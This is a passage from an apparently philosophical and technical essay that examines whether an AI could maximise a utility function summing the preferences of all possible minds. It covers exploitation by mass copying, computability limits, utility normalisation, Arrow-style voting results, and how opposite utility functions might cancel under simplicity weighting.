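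Shulman and Bostrom treat whether to create such minds and what to do once they exist as separate questions. Someone who sees no reason to create the million copies can refuse. But if someone else has already created them, they exist as much as the ten do, and a simple utilitarian would have to transfer everything to whichever minds benefit most. A universal utility function over existing minds would therefore be easy to exploit, because anyone who wanted the AI to serve them could make a million copies of a mind that shares their goals.

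### Possible repairs

The obvious fix is to count only the minds that existed on a particular date, with the desires they had then. The million copies would not count, and the AI would gain nothing by altering the ten, because it would still go by their earlier desires. The date would have to be in the past, or people with spare hardware would rush to make copies before it. But a child born a day after the date would count only if someone in the original set cared about her. The same would be true of any digital mind created later, even one that suffered badly.

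Fixing desires at a date also preserves moral mistakes. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked whether an AI should work out humanity's values once, when it starts, or keep revising them as people change. If someone reprogrammed everybody to like murder, an AI that kept revising would end up promoting murder. But, the reader pointed out, someone brought here from 1800 shouldn't refuse to listen to modern arguments against slavery. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a middle course, in which the starting point is fixed but moral arguments can change the values that develop from it. This is more promising than a fixed list of desires, but the AI would need to tell good arguments from manipulation, which would be especially hard when it was making the arguments itself.

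Another repair is to make copies share a vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for people who could duplicate themselves. If the million copies together count as one mind, making them gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is less than 9. But a manufacturer could give each mind a slightly different personality, or a button of a slightly different red, and claim that none of them was a copy. The designers would need a way to measure how similar two minds are, and a reason why similarity should reduce a mind's weight when identical twins each get a full vote. The rule could instead make creators share their vote with every mind they create, however different, but then a mind's influence would depend on who made it.

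Governments could also limit how many minds anyone creates. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who can produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris into a reactor. They expect societies would respond with quotas, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Most people would accept such limits, but they restrict reproductive freedom and have to bind the AI as well as its users.

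Some philosophers would exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, and this might also exclude the wish for a red button. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this would help much. Designers could give digital minds a wish for love, knowledge and achievement, satisfy it with few resources in virtual reality, and make sure the minds endorsed their own desires. To exclude these minds, the AI would have to discount things that people value in their own lives.

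The last option is to stop maximising a single sum and reserve a share for the minds that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would rate this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It may also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world vastly richer. The split is very attractive as a bargain made in advance, but the digital minds could vote to end it once they were in the majority. One remedy is to create mostly minds that want to uphold the arrangement, using the same technique that produced a million minds that want a red button. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this remedy, but they also ask whether it is objectionable to engineer someone's preferences to secure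 their consent.

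## Could such a function be defined and computed?

Suppose the designers want a universal utility function for the largest population, every mind that a program could implement. They would have to list the programs, identify which are minds, work out what each mind wants, put those wants on one scale, add them up, and find the action with the highest total. The 2011 commenter doubted that the function would be computable but didn't say which of these steps would fail.

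An attempt to define and compute such a function could fail in several ways. A task is impractical if a program that always finishes could do it, but only with more time or hardware than anybody has. It is approximable if a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right answer, even though there may be no way to tell how close they are. Some tasks can't be done by any program, even in that weak sense. And some questions have no single right answer until somebody makes a further choice, so more computing doesn't help.

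### Listing the programs

A program is a finite string of symbols. If the symbols are 0 and 1, a machine can print every string in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), and each program will appear after a finite time. Programs are therefore countable, which means that each can have its own whole number. If some minds depend on physical processes that no program can imitate, the list leaves them out, but so does the usual definition of a possible mind.

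Getting far down the list takes a great deal of computation. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer that took 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run one step of each. A hundred bits can store roughly a twelve-letter word, so a program for anything like a mind would come far later in the list.

### Picking out the minds

Most strings on the list are gibberish, and many of the rest are programs that do things like sort numbers, so the designers need a test to pick out the minds. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

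The proof is short. Suppose someone had a checker that always said correctly whether a program behaves like a mind. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like some known mind. If P finishes, the new program behaves like that mind, and the checker answers yes. If P runs for ever, the new program never does anything, and the checker answers no. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. (If a designer insists that a program that does nothing is a mind, the same trick works with a program that isn't one in place of the known mind.)

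Rice's theorem rules out a test for minds that works on every program, but people can still prove a great deal about particular programs. What the designers can compute also depends on how they define a mind. If a program counts as soon as it passes some test in a finite time, the AI can run one step of the first program, then two steps of the first two, and so on, adding each program to a list of minds when it passes. This list approximates the full set of minds, and every mind gets onto it eventually, but the AI can't in general rule out a program that hasn't passed yet. If a mind has to respond sensibly to every possible input, the problem is harder, because no program can confirm every genuine mind.

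The designers could avoid the test by counting every program as a mind. Researchers who study idealised prediction do something similar. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions, so a universal predictor has to include the defective ones. But a predictor can learn to ignore a bad program, whereas an AI that counts number-sorting programs as minds has to decide what they want.

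Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A program can easily check whether another program has fewer than a thousand characters, or whether it consists of a standard planning routine followed by a table of goals. The designers could therefore generate minds from a template instead of searching for them. Every program on the list would then have explicit goals. No human being is built like that, so the list would leave out human minds, which are the only ones the designers know well.

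### Reading off what each mind wants

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) points out that any agent can be rewritten as a utility maximiser. The utility function assigns 1 to a history of the agent's actions and observations if every action in it is the one the agent would take, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly like the original.

This makes the step easy, but the resulting utility functions are useless. A drowning swimmer thrashes about, so thrashing gets a 1. Each function gives a 1 to whatever its mind does, so an AI that added them up would score every mind 1 wherever it runs and have no reason to throw the swimmer a rope.

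A useful method has to separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues that. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied whether an observer can do this from behaviour. They described an agent as a reward function, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assumed the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

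A woman who eats a slice of cake every afternoon may like cake and be good at getting what she likes. She may instead hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what would please her, or she may want nothing and eat the cake by reflex. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner (the process that turns a reward function into behaviour). They also drew on an earlier result about corrupted rewards. If an AI has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall possible on any reward function.

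Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. A program for the first account of the cake-eater becomes a program for the second with two changes of sign, one in what she wants and one in how she pursues it, so the two accounts are about equally simple. The account on which she wants nothing is close to the simplest of all, because it needs little more than a record of what she does. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to give her cake.

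They also argued that any account people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human wants would have to include many such details. This claim about complexity is a conjecture. The other results hold only for programming languages that can concisely express operations such as a change of sign. Someone could invent a language in which the right account was the shortest program, but they would have to know the right account first.

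An AI working through a list of programs has an advantage over Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because it can read the code as well as predict the behaviour. If the code looks up values in a table before every choice, the AI could naturally take the table to show what the mind wants, though this is still an assumption that goes beyond the behaviour, and many minds will have no such table. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. There is much less reason to trust these assumptions with a mind that has nothing in common with us except that a program could implement it.

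Extrapolation adds a further problem if a mind's volition is whatever it would settle on after unlimited reflection. The AI can simulate the reflection but can't in general know whether the mind will change its view again. The designers could stop the simulation after a fixed time, say a thousand simulated years, but minds reflect at different speeds, and some may be at a foolish intermediate stage when it ends.

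### Putting the wants on one scale

Even if the AI had a utility function for each mind, it couldn't add them until it had chosen a scale for each. Range normalisation sets every mind's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Variance normalisation rescales each mind's utilities so that their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, is 1.

Suppose the AI can turn a valley into forest, grassland or a sheet of glass. The first mind wants forest and is indifferent between the other two, so its utilities are 1, 0 and 0. The second mind likes glass best and slightly prefers forest to grassland, with utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1. Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them, and forest has the highest total, with 1.2 against 1 for glass.

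To calculate a standard deviation, the designers must decide how much weight to give each outcome. If the three count equally, the standard deviations are 0.471 and 0.432. Dividing each mind's utilities by its own standard deviation and adding the results gives 2.58 for forest and 2.31 for glass. But if glass is seldom an option, and the designers weight forest and grassland at 45% each and glass at 10%, the standard deviations become 0.497 and 0.286. The second mind's is now much smaller because its utilities for the two common outcomes differ little. Dividing by this smaller number enlarges its utilities enough to give glass the higher total.

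| Normalisation | Forest | Grassland | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Variance, outcomes weighted equally | 2.58 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Variance, weights of 45%, 45% and 10% | 2.71 | 0 | 3.49 |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for normalising by variance. They mostly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, though they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They want to give each theory equal influence on the decision. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If this is ordinary straight-line distance, theories have equal influence when they have equal variance.

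They also make a persuasive case against range normalisation. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% to a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the first theory as that worst outcome is on the second. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the first theory is far below 1%. In a sum over minds, a mind that sorts everything into acceptable and unacceptable would have outsized influence for the same reason.

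Wishes that nobody can grant also distort the range. A commenter on Dolores's *Brief Question about FAI approaches* imagined two agents with identical preferences, except that one also strongly wants the Milky Way to have an odd number of stars. Suppose both value a garden at 1, and the agent who cares about the stars values an odd number of them at 99. Its range is 100, so after rescaling its garden counts for 0.01 and the other agent's for 1. The AI can't change the number of stars, but it will side with the other agent in every dispute over gardens.

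The argument for variance is weaker than these objections to range. If the designers measure distance by the largest single difference instead of in a straight line, the same reasoning supports range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think straight-line distance is more natural, and they have a second argument based on voting power, but they present their conclusion as tentative. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed, because they found no method that was clearly the best.

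Variance normalisation also needs weights for all the options the AI could ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would take them from the probabilities the decision-maker assigns before it has any evidence. For a universal utility function, the designers would have to supply these probabilities, and as the valley example shows, their choice could decide between forest and glass. Normalisation is partly a computing problem, since finding a maximum over an endless list of outcomes may be possible only by approximation, but even an AI with unlimited computing power would need somebody to choose the method.

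### Using rankings instead of strengths

Designers could try to avoid this choice by ignoring strengths and using only the order in which each mind ranks the outcomes. But in 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that, for a finite group with at least three options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. Unanimity requires that if everybody prefers x to y, so does the group. Independence requires that the group's ranking of x and y depend only on how its members rank those two. The third condition rules out a dictator, someone whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.

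All possible minds form an infinite group, however, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rule does meet the conditions for infinite groups. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, asked whether a computer could use such a rule. He numbered the members (0, 1, 2 and so on) and considered only cases where an algorithm can tell, for any member, whether that member prefers x to y. He called a rule pairwise computable if, for each pair of options, some algorithm can work out the group's preference from any description of the members' preferences between the two. He proved that any pairwise computable rule that satisfies Unanimity and Independence has a dictator. He later showed that a rule can satisfy both conditions without a dictator and still be pairwise computable if the algorithm can use a certain "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no program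 can answer.

Mihara's theorem applies only to voting rules that satisfy Unanimity and Independence, and he counts ordinary majority voting among the rules that a computer can follow. Hall's summary of the theorem in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2023), that only dictatorial voting systems are computable in any sense, is therefore too broad.

The theorem doesn't apply to a sum of normalised utilities either, because such a sum uses strengths and violates Independence. Suppose the first mind in the valley comes to hate grassland, so that its utilities are 1 for forest, −9 for grassland and 0 for glass. Range normalisation turns these into 1, 0 and 0.9. Glass now beats forest by 1.9 to 1.2, although neither mind has changed its view about forest and glass. Mihara's theorem therefore doesn't rule out the universal utility function, but it does rule out one attractive way of avoiding a common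 scale.

### Adding infinitely many terms

Equal weights won't work for an endless list of minds. If every mind has a weight of 1 and gives both forest and glass a score of at least 0.1, both totals are infinite and the AI can't compare them. The weights have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

Simplicity weighting achieves this by giving each mind the weight 2 to the power of minus K. A mind whose shortest program has 10 bits gets 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program has 20 bits gets 1/1,048,576. The weights have a finite sum if no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another. If someone tossed a fair coin forever and wrote down 0 or 1 each time, the chance that the sequence would begin with a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024. No sequence can begin with two different programs, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. If each mind's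 utilities lie between 0 and 1, the weighted total for any outcome does too.

K is not computable. If it were, a short program could search for the first object whose K is more than a million bits and print it. That program would describe the object in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. But the AI can approximate K by running all programs in parallel and lowering its estimate of an object's K whenever it finds a shorter program that produces the object.

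The designers can also avoid K by giving each program on the list a weight that depends on its position: 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. After the first twenty programs, all the others together can change the total by less than one millionth. The AI can then calculate the sum to any accuracy, provided it can calculate each mind's utility. The price is that the order of the list matters enormously, and a mind counts again for every program that implements it. (Simplicity weights have a similar weakness, because they depend on the choice of programming language.)

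All this assumes that utilities have an upper and a lower limit. A commenter on Dolores's post imagined a mind whose utility is the number of kittens in existence. It is indifferent between one kitten for certain and a 1/N chance of N kittens, however large N is. Rescaling its utility to the range from 0 to 1 can't preserve this indifference, because one kitten would have to be worth at most 1/N for every N, and so worth nothing. If the universe has room for only a limited number of kittens, rescaling works, but each kitten may be worth almost nothing.

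Unbounded utilities also cause problems for a single agent that is uncertain about the world. Ray Solomonoff proposed giving some probability to every hypothesis that a program can express, and more to the simpler ones. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that an agent that does roughly this, and has a computable utility function, gets well-defined expected utilities only if that function is bounded.

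His proof uses the fact that very short programs can print extremely large numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before finishing. For any computable function, B(n) is larger for infinitely many values of n. The probabilities of the agent's hypotheses can't shrink as fast as B(n) grows, because they never fall below a certain positive computable function. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore involve utilities so large that, even after multiplying by their small probabilities, each contributes at least 1 to the sum. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on what it perceives. If utility is unlimited both upwards and downwards in a way that a program can detect, the expected utility of every plan is undefined, so the agent can't choose between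 plans.

De Blanc's theorems are about one agent's uncertainty, but the same thing can happen in a sum over minds if the designers weight minds by simplicity and leave their utilities unlimited. A short program can describe a mind that assigns a gigantic number to Saturn being green, and other minds will assign still larger numbers to something else. Limiting every mind's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 solves both problems, because the universal utility function is then bounded too. This is the simplest remedy, and de Blanc suggests bounded utility for his own agent, but it misrepresents the mind that cares about kittens.

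### Finding a best action

An AI can have a finite utility for every outcome and still have no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a button that gives the agent utility only the first time it presses it. Pressing it at step t gives 1 − 1/t, so the agent gets 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. Whichever step the agent chooses, waiting one more step would be better, but if the agent never presses the button, it gets nothing.

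Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best plan exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited without pressing, its final utility might still be 0 or nearly 1.

A weighted sum of continuous functions is continuous if the functions all lie between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite sum. The universal utility function would therefore have a best plan if every mind on the list had continuous preferences. But a list of all possible minds will include some that care about the button. The designers could remove those minds or settle for a plan that is nearly the best, which always exists when the function is bounded. In the button example, pressing at step 1,001 gives a utility of more than 0.999.

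Finding the best plan is harder than knowing that one exists. Wyeth and Hutter's work builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, treats simpler ones as more probable, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with other utility functions. They show that, under certain conditions, a program can produce estimates that rise towards the value of the best plan. But if the AI's estimates for two plans are 0.61 and 0.58, the second may still rise above the first, and the AI may have no way of knowing how long to wait before choosing.

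Wyeth and Hutter also found that the values can depend on how the designers interpret a hypothesis that stops making predictions. In one example, an agent can choose a safe action that always pays 1 or a risky one that pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before it pays. A payment at step t is multiplied by (1/2)^t. If the end means death, with no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. They propose another reading, in which the hypothesis has merely run out of information and the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The lowest payment in this example is 1, so even the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it to playing safe. The values are easier to approximate in general under the second reading, but Wyeth and Hutter admit that this doesn't justify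 such pessimism, and they call their analysis exploratory.

### How much does uncomputability matter?

AIXI isn't computable either, but researchers still find it useful as a standard. A program can approximate AIXI's choices in the limit, and its designers can ask which simplifications do the least damage. Someone who rejects the universal utility function merely because no program could compute it exactly would also have to reject AIXI as an ideal.

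Coherent extrapolated volition is also far out of practical reach. Nobody can model one human brain in enough detail to predict what that person would want after centuries of thought, let alone do so for more than eight billion people who influence one another. If a program can imitate a brain, enough computing power would probably make this possible for any fixed period of reflection, whereas no amount would make it possible in general to pick out all possible minds.

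The steps that depend on a choice are a more serious objection than the uncomputable ones. Two teams who start with the same programming language and the same description of AIXI are trying to approximate the same thing. To build the same universal utility function, they would also have to agree on how to interpret behaviour and how to normalise utilities. Otherwise, even with the same list of minds, the same weights and unlimited computers, they could disagree about whether the woman wants cake or whether the valley should be forest or glass.

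CEV needs such choices too, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about human beings and people's preferences also need a common scale. But its designers can draw on what people already understand about one another, and they can check some of the AI's guesses by asking people. Designers can't ask minds that don't exist, and they would have much less to support their guesses about what those minds want.

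## Would opposite utility functions cancel?

Even if the designers overcame all these obstacles and could add up what every possible mind wants, the total might favour no outcome over any other. As the 2011 commenter pointed out, each mind with utility function U has a possible opposite with −U, which dislikes every outcome exactly as much as the first likes it. With some weights, these opposites might all cancel out.

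A mind with the opposite utility function is almost certainly possible. If a program scores each outcome and pursues the one with the highest score, a programmer can put a minus sign in front of the score without changing the program's knowledge or planning. The transistor example in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* relies on a similar reversal.

However, two utility functions cancel only if they are exact opposites. The opposite of a woman who wants to live is a mind that wants *her* to die just as strongly, not a man who wants to die himself. The opposite of a kind person wants everyone that person cares about to suffer. Few people would want to please such minds, but a population of all possible minds includes them.

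### Two minds and three outcomes

Suppose again that the AI can turn a valley into forest, grassland or a sheet of glass. One mind gives these outcomes utilities of 3, 1 and −2, so its opposite gives them −3, −1 and 2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first mind's utilities become 1, 0.6 and 0. The opposite of a utility U on this scale is 1 − U, so the second mind's become 0, 0.4 and 1.

| | Forest | Grassland | Glass |
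|---|---|---|---|
| First mind | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Its opposite | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First mind, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Its opposite, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling changes the total but not the tie. Normalising by variance wouldn't break it either, because U and −U have the same standard deviation.

If every mind has a partner like this, the AI is indifferent between all outcomes. Humanity's wish to survive is included in the sum, but the wishes of minds that don't exist exactly offset it. Every action therefore counts as maximal, including turning the valley, or the Earth, into glass, and doing nothing scores no higher. A program that breaks ties by taking the first option on its list would turn the Earth into glass if that option came first.

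The tie is also fragile, because a maximiser responds to any difference between totals, however small. If one mind with a billionth of the total weight had no opposite, and everything else cancelled, the AI would do whatever that mind wanted. The commenter's argument therefore works only if the weights of opposites match exactly.

### Equal weights on an endless list

If the list of minds is endless, giving every mind a weight of 1 doesn't guarantee that opposites cancel, because the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose the list contains endlessly many minds that give forest a utility of 1, and their opposites, which give it −1. If the designers list each mind next to its opposite, the running total returns to 0 after every pair. If they instead list two forest-lovers, then one opposite, and keep repeating that pattern, each mind and its opposite still appear exactly once, but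 the running total rises by 1 with every three minds, without limit.

The argument works if the designers give the same weight to both members of each pair and let the weights shrink from one pair to the next. For example, they could give each mind in the first pair a weight of 1/4, each in the second 1/8, each in the third 1/16, and so on. These weights add up to 1. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, the order of addition no longer matters, and the total is 0 for every outcome.

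There is a good case for treating the members of a pair alike. Someone who wants all possible minds to count, without judging what they want, seems to have no reason to favour a mind that wants people to live over one that wants them dead. On this view, the cancellation results from complete impartiality between possible minds, not from a flaw in the mathematics. A defender of the universal utility function needs a reason for unequal weights that doesn't rely on human values, and simplicity is the obvious candidate.

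### What simplicity weighting leaves over

Simplicity weighting halves a utility function's weight for every extra bit in K, the length of its shortest program. Adding one instruction that reverses the sign of the result turns the shortest program for U into a program for −U, and the shortest program for −U into a program for U. K(U) and K(−U) therefore differ by at most a constant, the length of that instruction, however complicated U is.

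Opposite utility functions cancel completely only if their shortest programs have exactly the same length, because a constant difference in length is a constant factor in weight. Suppose the shortest program for U is 10 bits long and the shortest for −U is 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. The difference is 3/4,096, so three quarters of the larger weight survives. A difference of one bit leaves half of it, and a difference of ten bits leaves 99.9%.

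The AI would therefore have preferences again, but they would depend on the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language in which the designers measure program lengths. Two languages could be alike except that a mind's program outputs scores to maximise in one and costs to minimise in the other. Programmers use both conventions. A 10-bit program that counts trees would describe a tree-lover in the first language and a tree-hater in the second. In each language the opposite mind needs two more bits, so it gets less weight. If nothing else affects the decision, an AI that uses the first language will plant trees and an AI that uses the second will fell them, though both consider the same minds and favour simplicity.

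### Bad reference machines

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies a similar problem in AIXI, the idealised agent that gives more probability to simpler environments. For some purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because changing it alters the K of any object by at most a constant. For example, the number of errors that Solomonoff's method of prediction makes on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's K, so changing the machine changes this limit by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such result can limit how much the choice of machine affects AIXI.

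"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a universal Turing machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The construction assumes that the agent cares only about its first m steps and chooses 0 or 1 at each. Every program on this machine starts with a string of m bits, and the machine reverses the agent's choice at each step where the string has a 1. If m is 1, then for every environment that rewards 0, a program of the same length produces one that rewards 1 in the same way. When all the strings are counted, the agent expects the same reward whatever it chooses, so every policy is optimal and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

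Here the commenter's cancellation comes from swapping labels instead of reversing signs, and the same can happen with minds. There are six ways to assign the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 to forest, grassland and glass. If six minds, one for each way, have equal weight, each outcome gets 1 twice, 0.6 twice and 0 twice, for a total of 3.2. Leaving exact opposites off the list therefore wouldn't prevent the AI from being indifferent if its designers gave equal weight to all the rearrangements of a mind's preferences.

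Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime exceeds m.

Their other machine gives AIXI a strong preference for a policy the designer chooses, such as doing nothing. The designer describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The machine gives this environment, for example, a hundred times as much weight as all the usual possibilities combined. On a scale from 0 to 1, any departure then has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI will keep doing nothing as long as it expects to get more than 0.01 that way. It will never learn that departing would not really end its rewards, because it could find out only by departing.

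The same construction works for a universal utility function. If the designers choose a language that gives one mind 99% of the weight, the others together can shift the total by at most 0.01. The AI will follow the favoured mind whenever that mind prefers one outcome to another by more than about 0.01 on its scale from 0 to 1. This is worse than AIXI's problem in one respect. AIXI's weights are beliefs, which evidence can correct if the agent explores enough, and Leike and Hutter mention agents with an extra drive to explore. But the weights on minds express how much each mind counts, and no observation of the valley would show that they were wrong.

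Leike and Hutter considered forbidding contrived machines, for example by requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translating program. The bad machine in the example above can meet this requirement. It needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the translation in the other direction is short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by studying how easily machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

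These results show that "simpler minds count more" is an incomplete instruction, and that someone who completes it badly or dishonestly can get almost any AI they like. Ordinary programming languages might still give sensible weights.

### A language in which opposites have equal weight

Designers could also choose a language that makes opposites cancel, as researchers have done in the related field of measuring machine intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of the total rewards it can expect in all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. Their rewards lay between 0 and 1, and some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, so even an agent that acts at random gets a positive score.

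In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a practical test by running agents in randomly generated environments. The first bit of each environment's program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards. When this bit is set at random, an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. They also ran each program twice, once with the bit on and once with it off, so that good luck in one run would tend to offset bad luck in the other.

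Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, worked out the theory behind this device. They allowed rewards from −1 to 1, where a negative reward is a punishment. Every environment then has a dual, which replaces each reward with a punishment of the same size and each punishment with a reward. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the original agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

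Suppose an agent chooses twice between pressing a left button and a right button. In the original environment, each left press gives a reward of 0.25 and each right press gives −0.25. In the dual environment, these rewards are swapped. The table shows the total reward for an agent that always presses left and for two agents that start with left but may switch to right.

| Agent | Original environment | Dual environment | Sum |
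|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Switches after a punishment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switches after a reward | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two agents are duals. Each one's result in either environment is minus the other's result in the opposite environment, and Alexander and Hutter proved that this holds in general. But the sums are exact opposites only if the two environments have the same weight. They therefore showed how to modify a programming language so that the shortest programs for an environment and its dual are always the same length.

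In the modified language, every program begins with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before. After NEG, it reverses the sign of all past rewards before giving them to the program, and reverses the sign of the reward the program produces. Swapping the keyword turns any environment into its dual without changing the program's length. The method works for any starting language, provided the machine can always identify where the encoded history at the end of its input begins.

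With such a language, an agent's score is always minus the score of its dual, so the scores are symmetric about zero. An agent that ignores rewards, like the one that always presses left, is its own dual, so its score equals minus itself and must be zero. Alexander and Hutter point out that unequal weights "would prevent cancellation", and an agent could then get credit for blind luck. They also argue that symmetry removes a bias, because calling rewards positive and punishments negative is only a convention, and researchers in a parallel universe could have adopted the opposite one.

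Alexander and Hutter described a symmetric language for which no program can determine even whether an agent's score is positive or negative. One environment and its dual have enough weight to determine the sign of the scores that matter in the example. The environment first gives the agent 0.01 and waits for it to type in a program. If the agent does so, the environment subtracts 0.51, runs the program, and adds 1 if the program ever finishes. An agent that types nothing therefore ends with 0.01, while one that types in a program ends with 0.5 if the program finishes and −0.5 if it runs for ever.

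The two results would cancel if an agent typed in the same program in the dual environment, but the first reward there is −0.01, so the agent can tell which environment it is in. It is therefore possible to design an agent that types in a chosen program only after a reward of 0.01 and otherwise types nothing. Its results in the two environments add up to 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 if the program finishes and −0.5 − 0.01 = −0.51 if it doesn't. Anyone who could compute the sign of every agent's score could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general. Alexander and Hutter chose this language to make the sign uncomputable, and they leave open whether the sign is computable for any symmetric language.

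Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, compared two kinds of symmetry. A measure is weakly symmetric if every agent that is its own dual scores zero, and strongly symmetric if every agent's score is minus its dual's. They proved that the two conditions are equivalent for any measure that adds up expected rewards with fixed, non-negative weights, even though the first looks much less demanding.

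The proof combines an agent with its dual. The combined agent behaves as if it tossed a coin at the start to decide which of the two to act as throughout. Swapping rewards and punishments only swaps heads and tails, so the combined agent is its own dual. Its expected score is the average of the two agents' scores. If the measure is weakly symmetric, this average is zero, so one score must be minus the other. Anyone who accepts weak symmetry must therefore accept full symmetry.

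### From agents to outcomes

The designers of a universal utility function could borrow the keywords POS and NEG, starting each mind's program with one of them and having NEG reverse the mind's utilities. Every mind would then have exactly the same weight as its opposite, so the AI would be indifferent to everything. This symmetry provides a sensible zero for a measure of intelligence, but it gives an AI no basis for choosing how to act. The designers would want to avoid it, and they would then be choosing a language based on which preferences remain after opposites cancel.

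The theorems don't cover this case, because they concern how agents perform across many environments, whereas the AI fixes one outcome that all the minds evaluate. The two sums have the same form if one treats each mind as an environment and its utility as the reward. But this analogy fails in an important respect, because an agent in the intelligence test visits one environment at a time and can respond to what happens there. The agent that switched after a punishment got a positive sum because it could tell from its first reward which environment it was in.

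An AI that chooses one future for the valley can't do the same, because it has to give the forest-lover and its opposite the same valley, even if it knows exactly what each wants. It is like the agent that always presses left, and the result that such agents score zero is the closest parallel to the commenter's argument.

If the AI instead meets the two minds in separate valleys, and each cares only about its own, the AI can plant one valley and turn the other to glass, giving both minds what they want. The two minds aren't exact opposites, because their utility functions concern different places. An AI that finds out which minds exist and serves each one where it lives can therefore do well even if the possible minds it might have met come in pairs with opposite utility functions.

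### Weighting minds by how often they arise

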